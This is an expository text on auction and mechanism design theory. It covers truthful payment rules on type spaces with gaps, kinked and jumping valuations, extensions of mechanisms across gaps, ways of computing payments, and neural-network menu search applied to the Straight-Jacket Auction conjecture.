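For a single good, Kos and Messner extend Myerson's formula to any closed and bounded set of types by filling the gaps between types in two ways. With the lowest type as the anchor, payments are highest when the winning probability stays constant across each gap and rises only at the next possible type. They are lowest when it rises as soon as the gap begins. In the example, if the second half chance starts at type 30, the formula prices it at 30 × 1/2 = 15. If it starts immediately above type 20, the price is 20 × 1/2 =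 10. These are the two ends of its interval. Designers can use this freedom to raise revenue, and *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (2025) does so for efficient rules on disconnected type spaces.

*Tropical Geometry and Mechanism Design*, by Crowell and Tran, describes all the truthful payments for rules with finitely many outcomes. If two payment rules are truthful, charging each type the smaller of her two payments is also truthful, and so is adding a constant to either rule. *Tropical* algebra uses the minimum and the sum in place of ordinary addition and multiplication. Crowell and Tran show that these operations produce every truthful payment rule from a short list of generators. To find the generators, we run Rochet's construction from each outcome and keep only one of any results that differ by a constant. The generators in the running example are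 (0, 10, 25), (0, 0, 15) and (0, 0, 10). To get Hart and Nisan's payments of 0, 5 and 18, we add 5 to the second list and 8 to the third, then take the smallest number for each type across all three lists. The number of generators equals the dimension of the payment set, counting shifts by a constant as one dimension, so revenue equivalence holds exactly when there is a single generator. With five outcomes there are at most five generators, although the set may have as many as 70 corners.

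### Valuations with kinks

With infinitely many outcomes, the allocation rule may not fix the payments, even when types fill an interval. Suppose a shop needs a quantity t of some good, with 0 < t ≤ 1. It loses 1 for each unit it is short and gains nothing from units beyond t. The supplier gives every shop exactly what it reports. Honesty is then optimal at any price per unit from 0 to 1. For s < t, the distance from s to t is t − s, while the distance back is zero. Heydenreich and colleagues note that Holmström used this valuation to show that uniqueness requires smoothness.

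The freedom in choosing payments depends on the allocation rule. If each shop gets half its demand, every shop is short and values another unit at 1, so the price must be 1 per unit. Heydenreich and colleagues also consider a supplier who divides one unit among several shops in proportion to their demands. This rule has unique payments, even though shops may get more than they need. If the supplier instead keeps whatever the shops do not need, each shop gets exactly its demand whenever total demand is at most 1, and the payments are no longer unique.

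Carbajal and Ely explain such cases by replacing the derivative in the envelope formula with a range. As in Milgrom and Segal's proof, the difference U(r) − v(f(t),r) is smallest at r = t. To the right of t, U must therefore rise at least as fast as the value of f(t), and to the left it can have risen at most as fast. If U has a derivative at t, it must satisfy

right slope of v(f(t),·) at t ≤ U′(t) ≤ left slope of v(f(t),·) at t.

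If the valuation is smooth, the two slopes are equal, which gives the usual formula. The shop's value for a quantity q stays constant as its type rises to q, then falls at a rate of 1. A shop that gets exactly its demand is at this kink, so U′(t) can be anything from −1 to 0.

Under a common limit on how fast values change with type and a technical condition on measurability, indirect utility on an interval that starts at a is

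U(t) = U(a) + ∫ₐᵗ s(r) dr,

where s(r) is some number in the range at r. The choice of s must also satisfy integral monotonicity, with s in place of v_t. One of Carbajal and Ely's examples shows why. A buyer with a type between 0 and 1 values each of the first t units of a good at t and loses t on each further unit. The seller gives her t units, where the range of slopes is from t to 3t. Payments of zero work, and so do payments of t²/2. Choosing 3t everywhere would give payments of −t²/2. Type 0, who values every quantity at zero, would then report a higher type to collect money.

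### A buyer who dislikes losses

Carbajal and Ely apply the theorem to a buyer who compares what she gets with what she expected. Let quantities range from 0 to 1, and suppose a buyer of type t expects to get quantity t and values each unit at t. If she gets less than t, each missing unit lowers her payoff by a further 1/2. Types are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and production is free.

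The most profitable rule gives nothing to types below 1/4, gives types from 1/4 to 3/4 exactly what they expect, and gives the full quantity of 1 to higher types. A buyer of type t in the middle group is at a kink. She would pay t + 1/2 per unit to avoid falling slightly short of her expectation, but only t per unit for slightly more, so she buys t at any marginal price between the two.

The other payments follow from indifference. Type 1/4 must be indifferent between buying nothing and buying 1/4. If she buys nothing, her disappointment is equivalent to losing 1/8. The quantity 1/4 is worth 1/16 to her, so its price is the sum, 3/16. Similarly, type 3/4 must be indifferent between buying 3/4 and buying 1, so the last quarter also costs 3/16. The price of the middle half can be anything between 1/4 and 1/2. The full quantity therefore costs between 5/8 and 7/8, and expected revenue is between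 0.302 and 0.427 under the same allocation rule. A revenue-maximizing seller charges the top of the range. If the buyer did not dislike losses, the seller would offer the full quantity for 1/2 and earn 0.25.

The width of the slope range also limits how much two payment rules can differ. If both give type a the same utility, their indirect utilities at t differ by at most the integral of the width from a to t. Here the width is 1/2 over an interval of length 1/2, so the limit is 1/4, which equals the gap between 5/8 and 7/8.

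The limit is not always this accurate. Kos and Messner consider an agent with a type t between 0 and 1 whose loss from outcome x is her distance from x if x is rational, and k times that distance otherwise, with k > 1. The rule assigns x = t. Almost every type is irrational and gets an outcome whose value, as a function of the agent's type, has slopes from −k to k at that type. The integral therefore allows a difference of up to 2kt between payment rules that agree at type 0. The true maximum is 2t, because the intermediate types on a short path can all be rational. Path lengths give exact bounds, but the integral is usually easier to compute.

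When valuations have kinks, payments outside Groves' scheme can also make an efficient rule truthful. Carbajal and Ely locate a public facility in a square city, but a single road shows the idea. Two residents live at points between 0 and 1 on the road, and each loses her distance from a library. Any site between their homes minimises the total distance, and the planner always chooses the home nearer to 0. Both residents then do best by reporting honestly, even without payments. The resident at the chosen site travels no distance, and the other can only move the library further away by lying. Groves' scheme would charge the first resident for the other's distance. That charge changes with the first resident's report, so the scheme cannot set all payments to zero.

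Kinks in the opposite direction do not create this freedom. Suppose a firm buys an input and then enters whichever of several markets is most profitable. Its value for the input is the largest of several smooth functions of its type, so at a kink the right slope exceeds the left slope. The range is empty there, so U cannot have a derivative. Since U has a derivative at almost every type, almost no type can be at such a kink under an implementable rule. Every implementable rule therefore determines the payments up to a constant. Carbajal and Ely show that uniqueness also holds when values are convex or differentiable in type, or when there are finitely many outcomes.

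### Values that jump

The allocation rule can also fail to fix the payments when values jump at a single type. Suppose types fill an interval, type t wins with probability Q(t) and values a winning probability q at w(t)·q, and both w and Q are nondecreasing. Then the payments that implement Q are unique up to a constant exactly when w and Q never jump on the same side of the same type.

The inequality that Apt and Heering used to compare two payment rules explains the result. If D is the difference between two rules that implement Q, then for s < t

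|D(t) − D(s)| ≤ (w(t) − w(s))(Q(t) − Q(s)).

If w and Q never jump together, then for any ε > 0 we can cut the interval finely enough that w or Q rises by less than ε on each step. The products on the right then sum to at most ε times the total rise of w and Q. Since ε can be as small as we like, D must be constant. If both jump as the type rises to some t, the extra winning probability can have any price per unit between the value just below t and the value at t.

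For example, suppose types run from 0 to 2 and the good is worth 0 to types below 1 and 1 to everyone else. If the seller sells only to types 1 and above, any price from 0 to 1 makes this rule truthful. If sales start at type 3/2 instead, the price has to be 1, because some buyers who value the good at 1 must go without it. If sales start at type 1/2, the price has to be 0, because some buyers who value the good at 0 must take it.

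## Type spaces with gaps

When the possible types form separate pieces, a seller can often charge more without changing who gets what. Such gaps can arise naturally, for example when a phone company needs a licence in one of two frequency bands, depending on its equipment, and the seller does not know which equipment it owns. The possible types then have a high value for one licence and a low value for the other, with nothing in between. Balcan, Prasad and Sandholm (2023), in *Bicriteria Multidimensional Mechanism Design with Side Information*, describe a landowner who sells mineral rights without knowing what lies underground. The mining firms know more, so the landowner expects their bids to cluster around either a high value or a low one. Some of the bids then show which values to expect from the other bidders, so one bidder's type space can depend on the others' reports.

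Auction rules can also create gaps in what bidders may report. With a minimum bid of 10 and increments of 5, a bidder can stay out or bid 10, 15, 20 and so on, but her value may be 12. Computer searches for good mechanisms often replace a continuous type space with a grid or a sample, which leaves similar gaps. In both cases the designer must also consider how the types in the gaps will behave.

### One constant for every type

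The licence seller does not have this problem, because the types in between cannot occur. Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm study such cases in *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces*. In their two-item example, one rival values B at 3 and another values A at 1. The phone company values A at a and B at b, and can use only one of them. Total value is a + 3 if the company gets A, b + 1 if it gets B, and 4 if it gets neither. The seller wants the efficient outcome, which has the highest total value.

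The following type space gives the same payments as theirs. The company is either an A type, with a between 4 and 6 and b between 1 and 3, or a B type, with a between 0 and 1 and b between 4 and 6. On a graph of the two values, the types form two separate rectangles. To be efficient, the seller must give A to every A type and B to every B type.

Under Groves' scheme, an agent pays

p = h − (the others' total value for the chosen outcome),

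where h depends only on the others' reports. This leaves the agent a utility of total value minus h. The rivals get a total of 3 if the company takes A and 1 if it takes B, so A costs h − 3 and B costs h − 1.

The standard version is the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) payment, which sets h to the total value the others would get if the agent stayed out. Here h is 4, so the company pays 1 for A and 3 for B, in each case the value lost by the rival it displaces.

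The seller can charge more, because every possible type of the company brings total value to at least 5. The *weakest-type* payment sets h to the lowest total value that any possible type produces. Here the weakest types are the B types with b = 4, so h is 5, A costs 2 and B costs 4. Balcan and colleagues credit the idea to Krishna and Perry (1998). *Efficient Mechanism Design*, Krishna and Perry's paper, proved that a generalised VCG mechanism raises the most revenue among efficient mechanisms when the planner knows the distribution of types. Balcan and colleagues adapt the idea to a seller who knows only which types are possible. They interpret the payment as the agent's full value minus a discount, where the discount is the total value with her type minus the total value with the weakest type. For example, a company of type (6,1) brings total value to 9, so its discount is 9 − 5 = 4 and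 it pays 6 − 4 = 2.

### A separate constant for each piece

As Holmstrom showed, Groves payments leave only one constant to choose when types are smoothly connected. The two rectangles are not connected, so the seller can choose the prices of A and B separately. They must satisfy four constraints:

- A costs at most 4, or type (4,3) would stay out.
- B costs at most 4, or type (1,4) would stay out.
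- A costs at most 1 more than B, or type (4,3) would take B.
- B costs at most 3 more than A, or type (1,4) would take A.

Both prices can therefore be 4. In terms of Groves payments, the constant is 7 for A and 5 for B.

| Payments | Constant for A | Constant for B | Price of A | Price of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Weakest type | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Best for the two rectangles | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

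Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm prove that the best efficient mechanism always has this form, with a separate constant for each outcome. They find the constants with a graph that has one node for each outcome and a starting node for not taking part. The length of the arc from the starting node to an outcome is the lowest total value among the types who should get that outcome. The length of the arc from outcome β to outcome α is the smallest loss in total value from giving β to a type who should get α. The best constant for each outcome is its shortest distance from the starting node.

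In the example, the direct arcs to A and B have lengths 7 and 5, the arc from B to A has length 3, and the arc from A to B has length 1. The direct arcs are the shortest paths, so the constants are 7 and 5. No arc between outcomes can be negative, because moving a type away from the efficient outcome never raises total value. The constants therefore always exist, whereas an arbitrary allocation rule must first pass Rochet's cycle test. These shortest-path distances also maximize every constant at once, so the seller does not need to know how likely the types are.

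Now suppose the A types can value B at anything from 1 to 5. Type (4,5) prefers B to A, but should get A because the rivals lose only 1 if the company takes A and 3 if it takes B. To stop this type from choosing B, the seller must price A at least 1 below B. B still cannot cost more than 4, so the price of A falls from 4 to 3. In the graph, the arc from B to A shrinks to 1, and the shortest path to A now runs through B, with length 5 + 1 = 6.

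Connecting the rectangles lowers prices further. Suppose we return to the original rectangles and add the types on the line segment from (1,4) to (4,1). Along this segment the efficient outcome switches from B to A at type (1.5, 3.5), where either licence brings total value to 4.5. This type must be indifferent between the licences, so B must cost exactly 2 more than A. It must also be willing to take part, so prices can be at most 1.5 for A and 3.5 for B. These are the weakest-type payments, which are the best efficient payments on any connected type space.

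The graph can also have one node for each connected piece of the type space instead of one for each outcome. All types in a piece share a constant, and two pieces that use the same outcome must have the same constant, since otherwise that outcome would have two prices. This can make the graph much smaller. If ten goods can each go to one of five bidders or stay with the seller, a graph with one node per outcome has about 60 million nodes, but a type space with two pieces needs only three.

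These payments depend on the seller being right about which types are possible. Suppose the company actually values A at 3 and B at 0. It then refuses both licences at a price of 4, so A goes to the rival who values it at 1, and total value is 4 instead of 6. Balcan and colleagues let the seller's information come from experts or machine-learning predictions, which may be wrong. Their mechanism randomly relaxes the prediction, so its guarantees weaken gradually as the prediction gets worse. They cite a result by Chenyang Xu and Pinyan Lu that deterministic auctions of a single good cannot avoid a sudden drop in guaranteed revenue once the prediction error passes some threshold.

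### Two ways to fill a gap

If types in the gaps can occur, the designer has to extend the mechanism to them. In the running example, types 0, 20 and 30 win with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1, and pay 0, 5 and 18. Hart and Nisan ask which truthful mechanisms defined for all types leave these three types' probabilities and payments unchanged.

The *keep-the-menu* extension offers the three original items to everyone. A half chance is worth t/2 to type t and costs 5, so buyers start taking it at type 10. Getting the good for certain is worth another t/2 and costs another 13, so they switch to it at type 26. The types now fill an interval, and Myerson's formula prices each half chance at the value of the lowest type who receives it:

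10 × 1/2 = 5 and 5 + 26 × 1/2 = 18.

The switch points reproduce the original payments.

The *keep-the-pricing* extension instead offers every winning probability q, at the lowest price that does not tempt any of the original types to switch. If type t has utility U(t), a probability q must cost at least qt − U(t) to keep her from switching to it. The lowest price that works for all three types is

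π(q) = max(0, 20q − 5, 30q − 12).

A chance of up to 1/4 is free. From 1/4 to 7/10, extra probability costs 20 per unit, and beyond 7/10 it costs 30. Types between 0 and 20 therefore take a free chance of 1/4, types between 20 and 30 pay 9 for a chance of 7/10, and types above 30 pay 18 for the good. Types 20 and 30 are each indifferent between several items and keep their original ones.

| Type | Keep the menu: chance, payment | Utility | Keep the pricing: chance, payment | Utility |
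|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1/4, 0 | 1.25 |
| 15 | 1/2, 5 | 2.5 | 1/4, 0 | 3.75 |
| 25 | 1/2, 5 | 7.5 | 7/10, 9 | 8.5 |
| 28 | 1, 18 | 10 | 7/10, 9 | 10.6 |
| 35 | 1, 18 | 17 | 1, 18 | 17 |

Hart and Nisan prove that every other extension gives each type a utility between those it gets under keep-the-menu and keep-the-pricing. The original items stay on the menu in any extension, so no type can do worse than under keep-the-menu. If a new item cost less than π(q), one of the original types would switch to it, so no type can do better than under keep-the-pricing. The bounds apply to utilities and menu prices but not to what a given type pays. Type 25 pays more under keep-the-pricing than under keep-the-menu, although no item is more expensive, because she buys a larger chance.

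Any convex utility function that lies between the two bounds and has slopes between 0 and 1 also comes from an extension. So there are infinitely many extensions when the bounds differ.

All of them give the original types the same payments because they have the same average winning probability in each gap. Suppose no possible type lies between s and t, and an extension gives the types in this gap an average winning probability of m. By Myerson's formula,

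p(t) − p(s) = tQ(t) − sQ(s) − (t − s)m.

Between 0 and 20, the keep-the-menu extension gives half the types nothing and the other half a chance of 1/2, while the keep-the-pricing extension gives all of them a chance of 1/4. In both extensions m is 1/4, so type 20 pays 10 − 20 × 1/4 = 5. Between 20 and 30, m is 7/10 in both extensions, so type 30 pays 20 − 10 × 7/10 = 13 more than type 20.

Monotonicity allows m to take any value from Q(s) to Q(t), and these values give exactly the payment intervals found earlier. Choosing payments on the gapped type space is therefore equivalent to choosing an average winning probability for each gap.

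The highest payments, 10 and 25, require the winning probability to stay constant across each gap, so there is only one way to fill it. Hart and Nisan prove that this is always the case for a mechanism that maximises revenue from one good, if that revenue is positive and finite and type 0 is possible. In the example, these payments maximise revenue when type 30 is exactly twice as likely as type 20. The seller then earns the same from a posted price of 20, a posted price of 30, or a coin toss between them, and this mechanism is equivalent to the coin toss.

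### The best auction on any set of numbers

Filling gaps also helps a seller who has not yet chosen an allocation rule. *Mechanism design for arbitrary type spaces* (Skreta 2006) proves that the seller of one good can fill in all the gaps, find the best auction for the resulting intervals, and use it on the original types. *Optimal Auctions with General Distributions* (Skreta 2007) sketches the proof. Filling the gaps adds constraints, so it cannot raise revenue. To show that it does not lower revenue either, Skreta starts with the best auction for the original types. Some type in each gap is indifferent between the outcomes of the two neighbouring original types, at their respective payments. Gap types below her get the lower neighbour's outcome and payment, and gap types above her get the upper neighbour's. This adds no options, so honesty remains optimal, and the added types have probability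 zero, so revenue does not change. In the running example, the indifferent types are 10 and 26, and the result is the keep-the-menu extension.

Skreta's theorem is consistent with the licence example, in which adding types between the rectangles lowered the best prices. An efficient seller must give the added types the efficient outcome, whereas Skreta's seller can let them choose from the existing menu. At a price of 4 for each licence, type (1.5, 3.5) would buy nothing, although efficiency requires it to get a licence.

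A gap does affect virtual values. Suppose type s has a positive probability g(s), and the next possible type is t. Raising type s's winning probability by a small amount raises the utility of every type from t upwards by t − s times that amount. The virtual value is therefore

φ(s) = s − (t − s)(1 − G(s))/g(s).

In the running example, φ(20) is zero when type 30 is twice as likely as type 20, which is why the seller was willing to give type 20 a lottery.

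Skreta's 2007 note omits the gap's width from this calculation, and its worked example is wrong as a result. In that example, one bidder's type is uniform between 0 and 1. The other's type is 1/6 with probability 1/3, and otherwise uniform between 1/3 and 1. The note gives type 1/6 a virtual value of 1/6 and concludes that the seller should never keep the good. But if the bidder with the gap were the only one, always selling would earn 1/6, while a price of 1/2 would earn 1/4. The correct virtual value of type 1/6 is

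1/6 − (1/3 − 1/6)(2/3)/(1/3) = −1/6.

With both bidders, the best auction is a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2. It earns 5/12, or about 0.417, compared with about 0.372 from the note's allocation rule. The error does not affect the theorem about filling gaps.

### Several goods

With several goods, a mechanism can have many extensions even if it is the only one that maximises revenue. Suppose a buyer values two goods at either (0,0) or (1,1), and the seller charges 2 for both. This extracts the buyer's full value, so no other mechanism earns as much. One extension, keep-the-menu, sells only the pair, at a price of 2. Another, keep-the-pricing, sells each good separately at a price of 1. A buyer of type (1.5, 0) buys nothing under keep-the-menu, but gains 0.5 under keep-the-pricing by buying the first good.

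Filling the gaps can also reveal properties that don't appear among the original types. In another of Hart and Nisan's examples, the first good costs 10, the second costs 20 and the pair costs 40. The possible types (0,0), (10,0), (0,20) and (20,30) pay 0, 10, 20 and 40. Among these four, a type with higher values for both goods always pays more. But in every extension to all types, type (1,21) buys the second good for 20, while type (20,29) buys the first for 10, despite having higher values for both goods.

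### Several agents

Keeping the menu always works for a single agent. With several agents, one agent's choice can change what the others get and so affect their incentives. Lundy and Fu (2020), in *Limitations of Incentive Compatibility on Discrete Type Spaces*, ask whether mechanisms that are truthful in dominant strategies on a finite set of types extend to the set's convex hull. Shahar Dobzinski, Fu and Robert Kleinberg had shown in 2015 that they always do if types are single numbers.

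They also do if the designer can always give any agent less. When one agent reports a type in a gap, the designer can let her choose from the menu created by the others' reports or take nothing, while the others get nothing and pay nothing. When two or more agents report types in gaps, nobody gets or pays anything. Honesty is optimal because an agent's report either selects from a menu fixed by the others' reports or has no effect on her.

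Many designers cannot give agents less, for example because every job may need a machine or every family a home. Lundy and Fu construct a truthful rule for two agents and three goods that has no truthful deterministic extension. The possible types are (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) and (1/3,1/3,1/3), and the designer can use only the joint outcomes that the rule already uses. Suppose agent 1 has the type (4/9, 4/9, 1/9), which lies in a gap. If agent 2 reports (1,0,0), truthfulness requires agent 1 to get the quantities (1,1,0), and the only joint outcome that allows this also gives agent 2 (1,1,0). If agent 2 reports (1/3,1/3,1/3), agent 1 must get (4,4,0), which leaves agent 2 with (2,2,0) or (4,4,0). Agent 2 therefore gets more as type (1/3,1/3,1/3) than as type (1,0,0), but type (1,0,0) values the increase more, which violates weak monotonicity. A similar rule with seven goods has no truthful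 extension even with lotteries.

Requiring the added types to participate can also greatly reduce revenue when the designer cannot give agents less, even with a single agent. Suppose a seller must give a buyer exactly one of k goods. The buyer either values one good at 1 and the rest at 0, or values every good at 1. The seller can give each type a good she values at 1 and charge everyone 1. The convex hull of these types also contains a type who values every good at 1/k and will pay at most 1/k for any good. A buyer who values every good at 1 can report this type, so she too will pay at most 1/k. If k is 100 and 99% of buyers value every good at 1, adding the types in the convex hull lowers revenue from 1 to at most about 0.02, even though the added types never occur.

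## Computing the payments

Rochet's construction defines payments as shortest-path lengths, and Myerson's formula defines them through an integral. The path lengths are routine to calculate if the designer has a list of types and the outcome each one gets. The integral can be harder to evaluate because the allocation rule may be slow to compute or may be a process that can run only once.

### Shortest paths for finitely many types

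The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest paths from one node of a graph to all the others, even if some arcs have negative length. It keeps a distance estimate for each type, which starts at zero for the chosen starting type and at infinity for the rest. In each round, type t's new estimate is the smallest of its old estimate and, for every other type s, the old estimate for s plus ℓ(s,t).

After k rounds, each estimate is the length of the shortest path with at most k arcs. With n types, a path that visits no type twice has at most n − 1 arcs. If there is no negative cycle, the estimates are therefore final after n − 1 rounds, and by Rochet's theorem they are truthful payments. One more round tests whether the rule is implementable. If any estimate still falls, the graph has a negative cycle and the rule is not implementable.

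We can run this on the earlier two-good example with types (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). The arcs from (0,0) to the other two types have length 1/4, the arcs back have length 0, and the arc from (0,1) to (1,0) has length 1. The arc from (1,0) to (0,1) has length −1/2 under the original rule and −1/4 under the repaired one. The table lists the estimates for the three types in order.

| Round | Repaired rule | Original rule |
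|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 2 | 0, 1/4, 0 | 0, 1/4, −1/4 |
| 3 (test) | 0, 1/4, 0 | −1/4, 1/4, −1/4 |

The repaired rule passes the test, with payments of 0, 1/4 and 0. Under the original rule, the estimate for (0,0) drops in the test round. If the algorithm records which arc caused each reduction, we can trace the drop from (0,0) to (0,1), then to (1,0), and back to (0,0). This is the negative cycle, so the designer also learns which outcomes conflict.

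Each round examines n(n − 1) arcs, so the running time grows as n³. If the rule uses only k outcomes, it is faster to use the allocation graph, which takes about nk steps to find the arc lengths and about k³ to run the algorithm. For 10,000 types and 20 outcomes, this reduces the work from about a trillion steps to about 208,000. With several agents, the designer needs one graph for each agent, based on the other agents' actual reports.

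The number of types is a more serious obstacle. If a buyer can have ten possible values for each of m goods, there are 10ᵐ types, and the designer has to know the outcome for each one.

### Reports that nobody made

When types are single numbers, Myerson's formula gives the payments without the graph. If type 0 gets zero utility, a bidder who reports b pays bQ(b) minus the integral of Q from 0 to b. Running the rule on the actual reports gives her allocation Q(b), but computing the integral also requires knowing what she would have received at every lower report.

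If the rule uses no lotteries, the designer only needs the lowest winning report, which binary search locates to within about a millionth of b in twenty further runs. With or without lotteries, one further run is enough if the payment only has to be right on average. The designer draws r uniformly between 0 and b, runs the rule with r in place of b, and charges b(Q(b) − Q(r)). The average of bQ(r) equals the integral of Q from 0 to b, so the expected payment is exactly Myerson's.

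For example, suppose a bidder wins a second-price auction by reporting 20 against her rival's 12. With probability 0.6, the sampled report is below 12 and would have lost, so she pays 20. Otherwise, it would also have won, and she pays nothing. On average she pays 12. She never pays more than her value, but honesty is now optimal only in expectation over the draw, so the method relies on bidders being risk-neutral.

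Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010) credit this method to Aaron Archer and coauthors in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*. With n agents, it takes n + 1 runs of the allocation rule, one for the allocation and one for each agent's payment. Ilya Segal observed that two runs are enough if the designer uses the second to compute the payment of one randomly chosen agent and scales up that agent's refund to compensate.

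### Payments from a single run

Sometimes even a second run is impossible. Suppose a website sells advertising by the click and learns which ads attract clicks by showing them. To compute an advertiser's payment, the website would need to know how many clicks the ad would have received if the advertiser had bid less. With a lower bid, it would have shown some visitors other ads, and it cannot know whether those visitors would have clicked on them.

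Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins compute the payments from the same run that produces the allocation. The obvious way to sample within that run changes the allocation rule, because it replaces each report, with a small probability μ, by a random lower one and uses the resulting allocation as the sample. The payments then have to match the integral of the changed rule, and sampling from that rule seems to require a further change.

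Repeating the replacement solves this. With probability 1 − μ, the mechanism keeps the bidder's report b. Otherwise it draws u uniformly between 0 and b and applies the same procedure to u, keeping it with probability 1 − μ and otherwise drawing again below u, and so on. After the first draw, the mechanism proceeds as if the bidder had reported u, so the allocation is an unbiased sample of the changed rule at a random lower report.

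The bidder pays b for each unit she gets. If the mechanism lowered her report, it also refunds 1/μ times that payment. It lowers her report with probability μ, so the expected refund equals the integral of the changed rule. The changed rule is still monotone, because for any given random draws a higher initial report leads to a higher final report. By Myerson's lemma, honest reporting is optimal in expectation.

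In the second-price example, suppose for simplicity that the mechanism lowers only the report of the bidder with type 20. She pays 20 if the mechanism leaves her report unchanged. If it lowers her report but keeps it above 12, she gets the good and a net refund.

| μ | Chance of losing the good | Average payment | Net refund when it occurs | Standard deviation of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.3% | 11.37 | 180 | 38 |
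| 0.01 | 0.6% | 11.94 | 1,980 | 126 |

A smaller μ disturbs the allocation less but makes the refunds rarer and larger. A seller can lose money on a single auction, but the risk averages out over many independent ones. Christopher Wilkens and Balasubramanian Sivan later proved that no method that runs the rule once and works for every monotone rule has a better worst-case trade-off between payment variance and lost value.

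With n agents, the mechanism produces the same outcome as the original rule with probability at least 1 − nμ. The loss in total value need not grow with n. If types are positive and the original rule maximises total value, the mechanism achieves at least 1 − μ/(2 − μ) of the maximum on average, which is 94.7% for μ = 0.1. This bound holds because the final reports average this fraction of the original ones, and the rule chooses the best outcome for the final reports.

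*Regret*, the usual measure of loss in the advertising problem, is the total value lost compared with always showing the best ad. Over T rounds, the regret of any deterministic mechanism that is truthful whatever visitors click on must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3). Babaioff and colleagues design a monotone learning rule and combine it with single-run payments to achieve growth of about T^(1/2), the best possible even without incentive constraints. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(1/2) is 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

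The single-run method also saves time when reruns are possible but slow. Suppose a buyer wants the cheapest route through a network whose links have different owners. The standard way to compute VCG payments is to find, for each link on the chosen route, the cheapest route that avoids it. The single-run method, which here raises reported costs instead of lowering reported values, needs only one search. With μ = 0.1, the route it chooses costs on average at most 12.5% more than the cheapest.

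### Scaling down a type with several dimensions

A list of values has no single "lower report", but we can multiply the whole list by a number λ between 0 and 1. Babaioff and colleagues use this to extend their method to cyclically monotone rules. Suppose values are linear in type and the type space contains the line segment from the zero type to every other type. Integrating along this segment, or *ray*, gives

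p(t) = t·f(t) − ∫₀¹ t·f(λt) dλ − U(0).

Here λ acts as a one-dimensional report. The designer can sample a single λ to estimate the integral, or use the recursive draw to scale down the report and then run the allocation rule only once. The changed rule remains cyclically monotone because λ does not depend on the report, and scaling every type in a cycle by the same λ does not change the sign of the cycle's length. The extension also requires nonnegative allocations.

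For example, under the earlier rule f(t) = ((3 + t₁)/4, t₂/4), type (1,1) gets an outcome worth 5/4 to her. If she reported the scaled-down type (λ,λ), she would get an outcome worth (3 + 2λ)/4 to her. She pays the difference, (1 − λ)/2, with λ drawn uniformly from [0,1]. Her average payment is 1/4, the same as under the formula (t₁² + t₂²)/8.

The ray formula produces payments even when a rule is not implementable, whereas Bellman–Ford detects the failure. For the earlier rule whose payments depended on the route, f(t) = ((3 + t₁ − 3t₂)/4, (3t₁ + t₂)/4), the formula charges 1/8 to each of the types (1,0) and (0,1), and type (0,1) then gains 1/2 by reporting (1,0). The designer must therefore establish cyclical monotonicity before using the formula. Babaioff and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is very restrictive, which makes the extension harder to apply than the one-dimensional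 method. Later work used the extension to price batch jobs in a cloud computing system.

### Searching over menus

A designer who cares about revenue and has no fixed allocation rule can choose outcomes and payments together. With finitely many types and lotteries allowed, this is a linear program, because revenue and the incentive constraints are linear in the unknown probabilities and payments. Curry, Fan and colleagues trace the approach to 2003 work by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm in *Automated Mechanism Design*. The main difficulty is the program's size. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017), a program for two bidders and three goods, with five possible values for each good, had about 100,000 unknowns and 4 million constraints and took 69 hours to solve. If the true types are continuous, rounding reports to a finite grid can also make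 lying profitable.

Dütting and colleagues' *RochetNet* avoids the incentive constraints for a single buyer by searching only over menus. It is a neural network that represents the buyer's indirect utility as

U(t) = max(0, w₁·t − π₁, …, w_J·t − π_J),

where each w is a list of winning probabilities and each π is a price. U is convex for any choice of these numbers, so every menu the program considers is truthful. Poor training can cost revenue but cannot create a reason to lie.

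Training adjusts the probabilities and prices to raise average revenue over a sample of types. A small price change usually makes no sampled buyer switch items, so the slope of revenue does not reflect the effect of switching. During training, the program therefore spreads each buyer over several items, with most weight on those she likes best. The final mechanism gives her the item she likes best. In five two-good problems with known solutions, menus of 1,000 items came within 0.002 of the maximum revenue, and each experiment took less than ten minutes.

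Dütting and colleagues also built *RegretNet*, which handles several bidders. Its training penalises gains from lying but does not rule them out. In one two-good problem it earned 0.554, while the best truthful mechanism earns 0.550. This is possible because bidders can still gain slightly by lying, though sampling error may also contribute. Such a mechanism therefore needs a separate check for truthfulness after training, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the tools for this check as limited to restricted settings.

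### The Straight-Jacket Auction

Menu search can also test conjectures. In *Duality and Optimality of Auctions for Uniform Distributions* (2014), Yiannis Giannakopoulos and Elias Koutsoupias studied one buyer whose values for m goods are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They proposed the *Straight-Jacket Auction*, a menu without lotteries in which a bundle's price depends only on how many goods it contains. The prices are set so that a buyer offered only r of the goods would buy something with probability r/(m + 1). For two goods, this gives the optimal menu described earlier.

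They proved that the auction is optimal for up to six goods and conjectured that it is optimal for any number. It was unclear whether the auction even existed for more than six goods until Joswig, Klimm and Spitz (2021) computed its prices for up to twelve in *Generalized permutahedra and optimal auctions*. Rochet reports that RochetNet's results agreed with the conjecture for up to ten goods. These results support the conjecture but don't prove it, because the search could have missed a better menu.

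Later results show how large that risk is. *Universal Representation of Generalized Convex Functions and their Gradients* (Nehzati, 2025) extends the search to values that are not linear in type by replacing each w·t with v(a,t). With linear values, the search handles up to 250 goods. The table compares its revenue per good with that of the Straight-Jacket Auction.

| Goods | Straight-Jacket Auction | Learned menu |
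|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| 4 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.324 | 0.321 |
| 12 | 0.361 | 0.353 |

With twelve goods, the learned menu earns about 2% less than a known menu, so the fact that training found no better menu only weakly supports the conjecture. Nehzati describes the conjecture as unproved beyond six goods, and it still appears to be open in late 2026.

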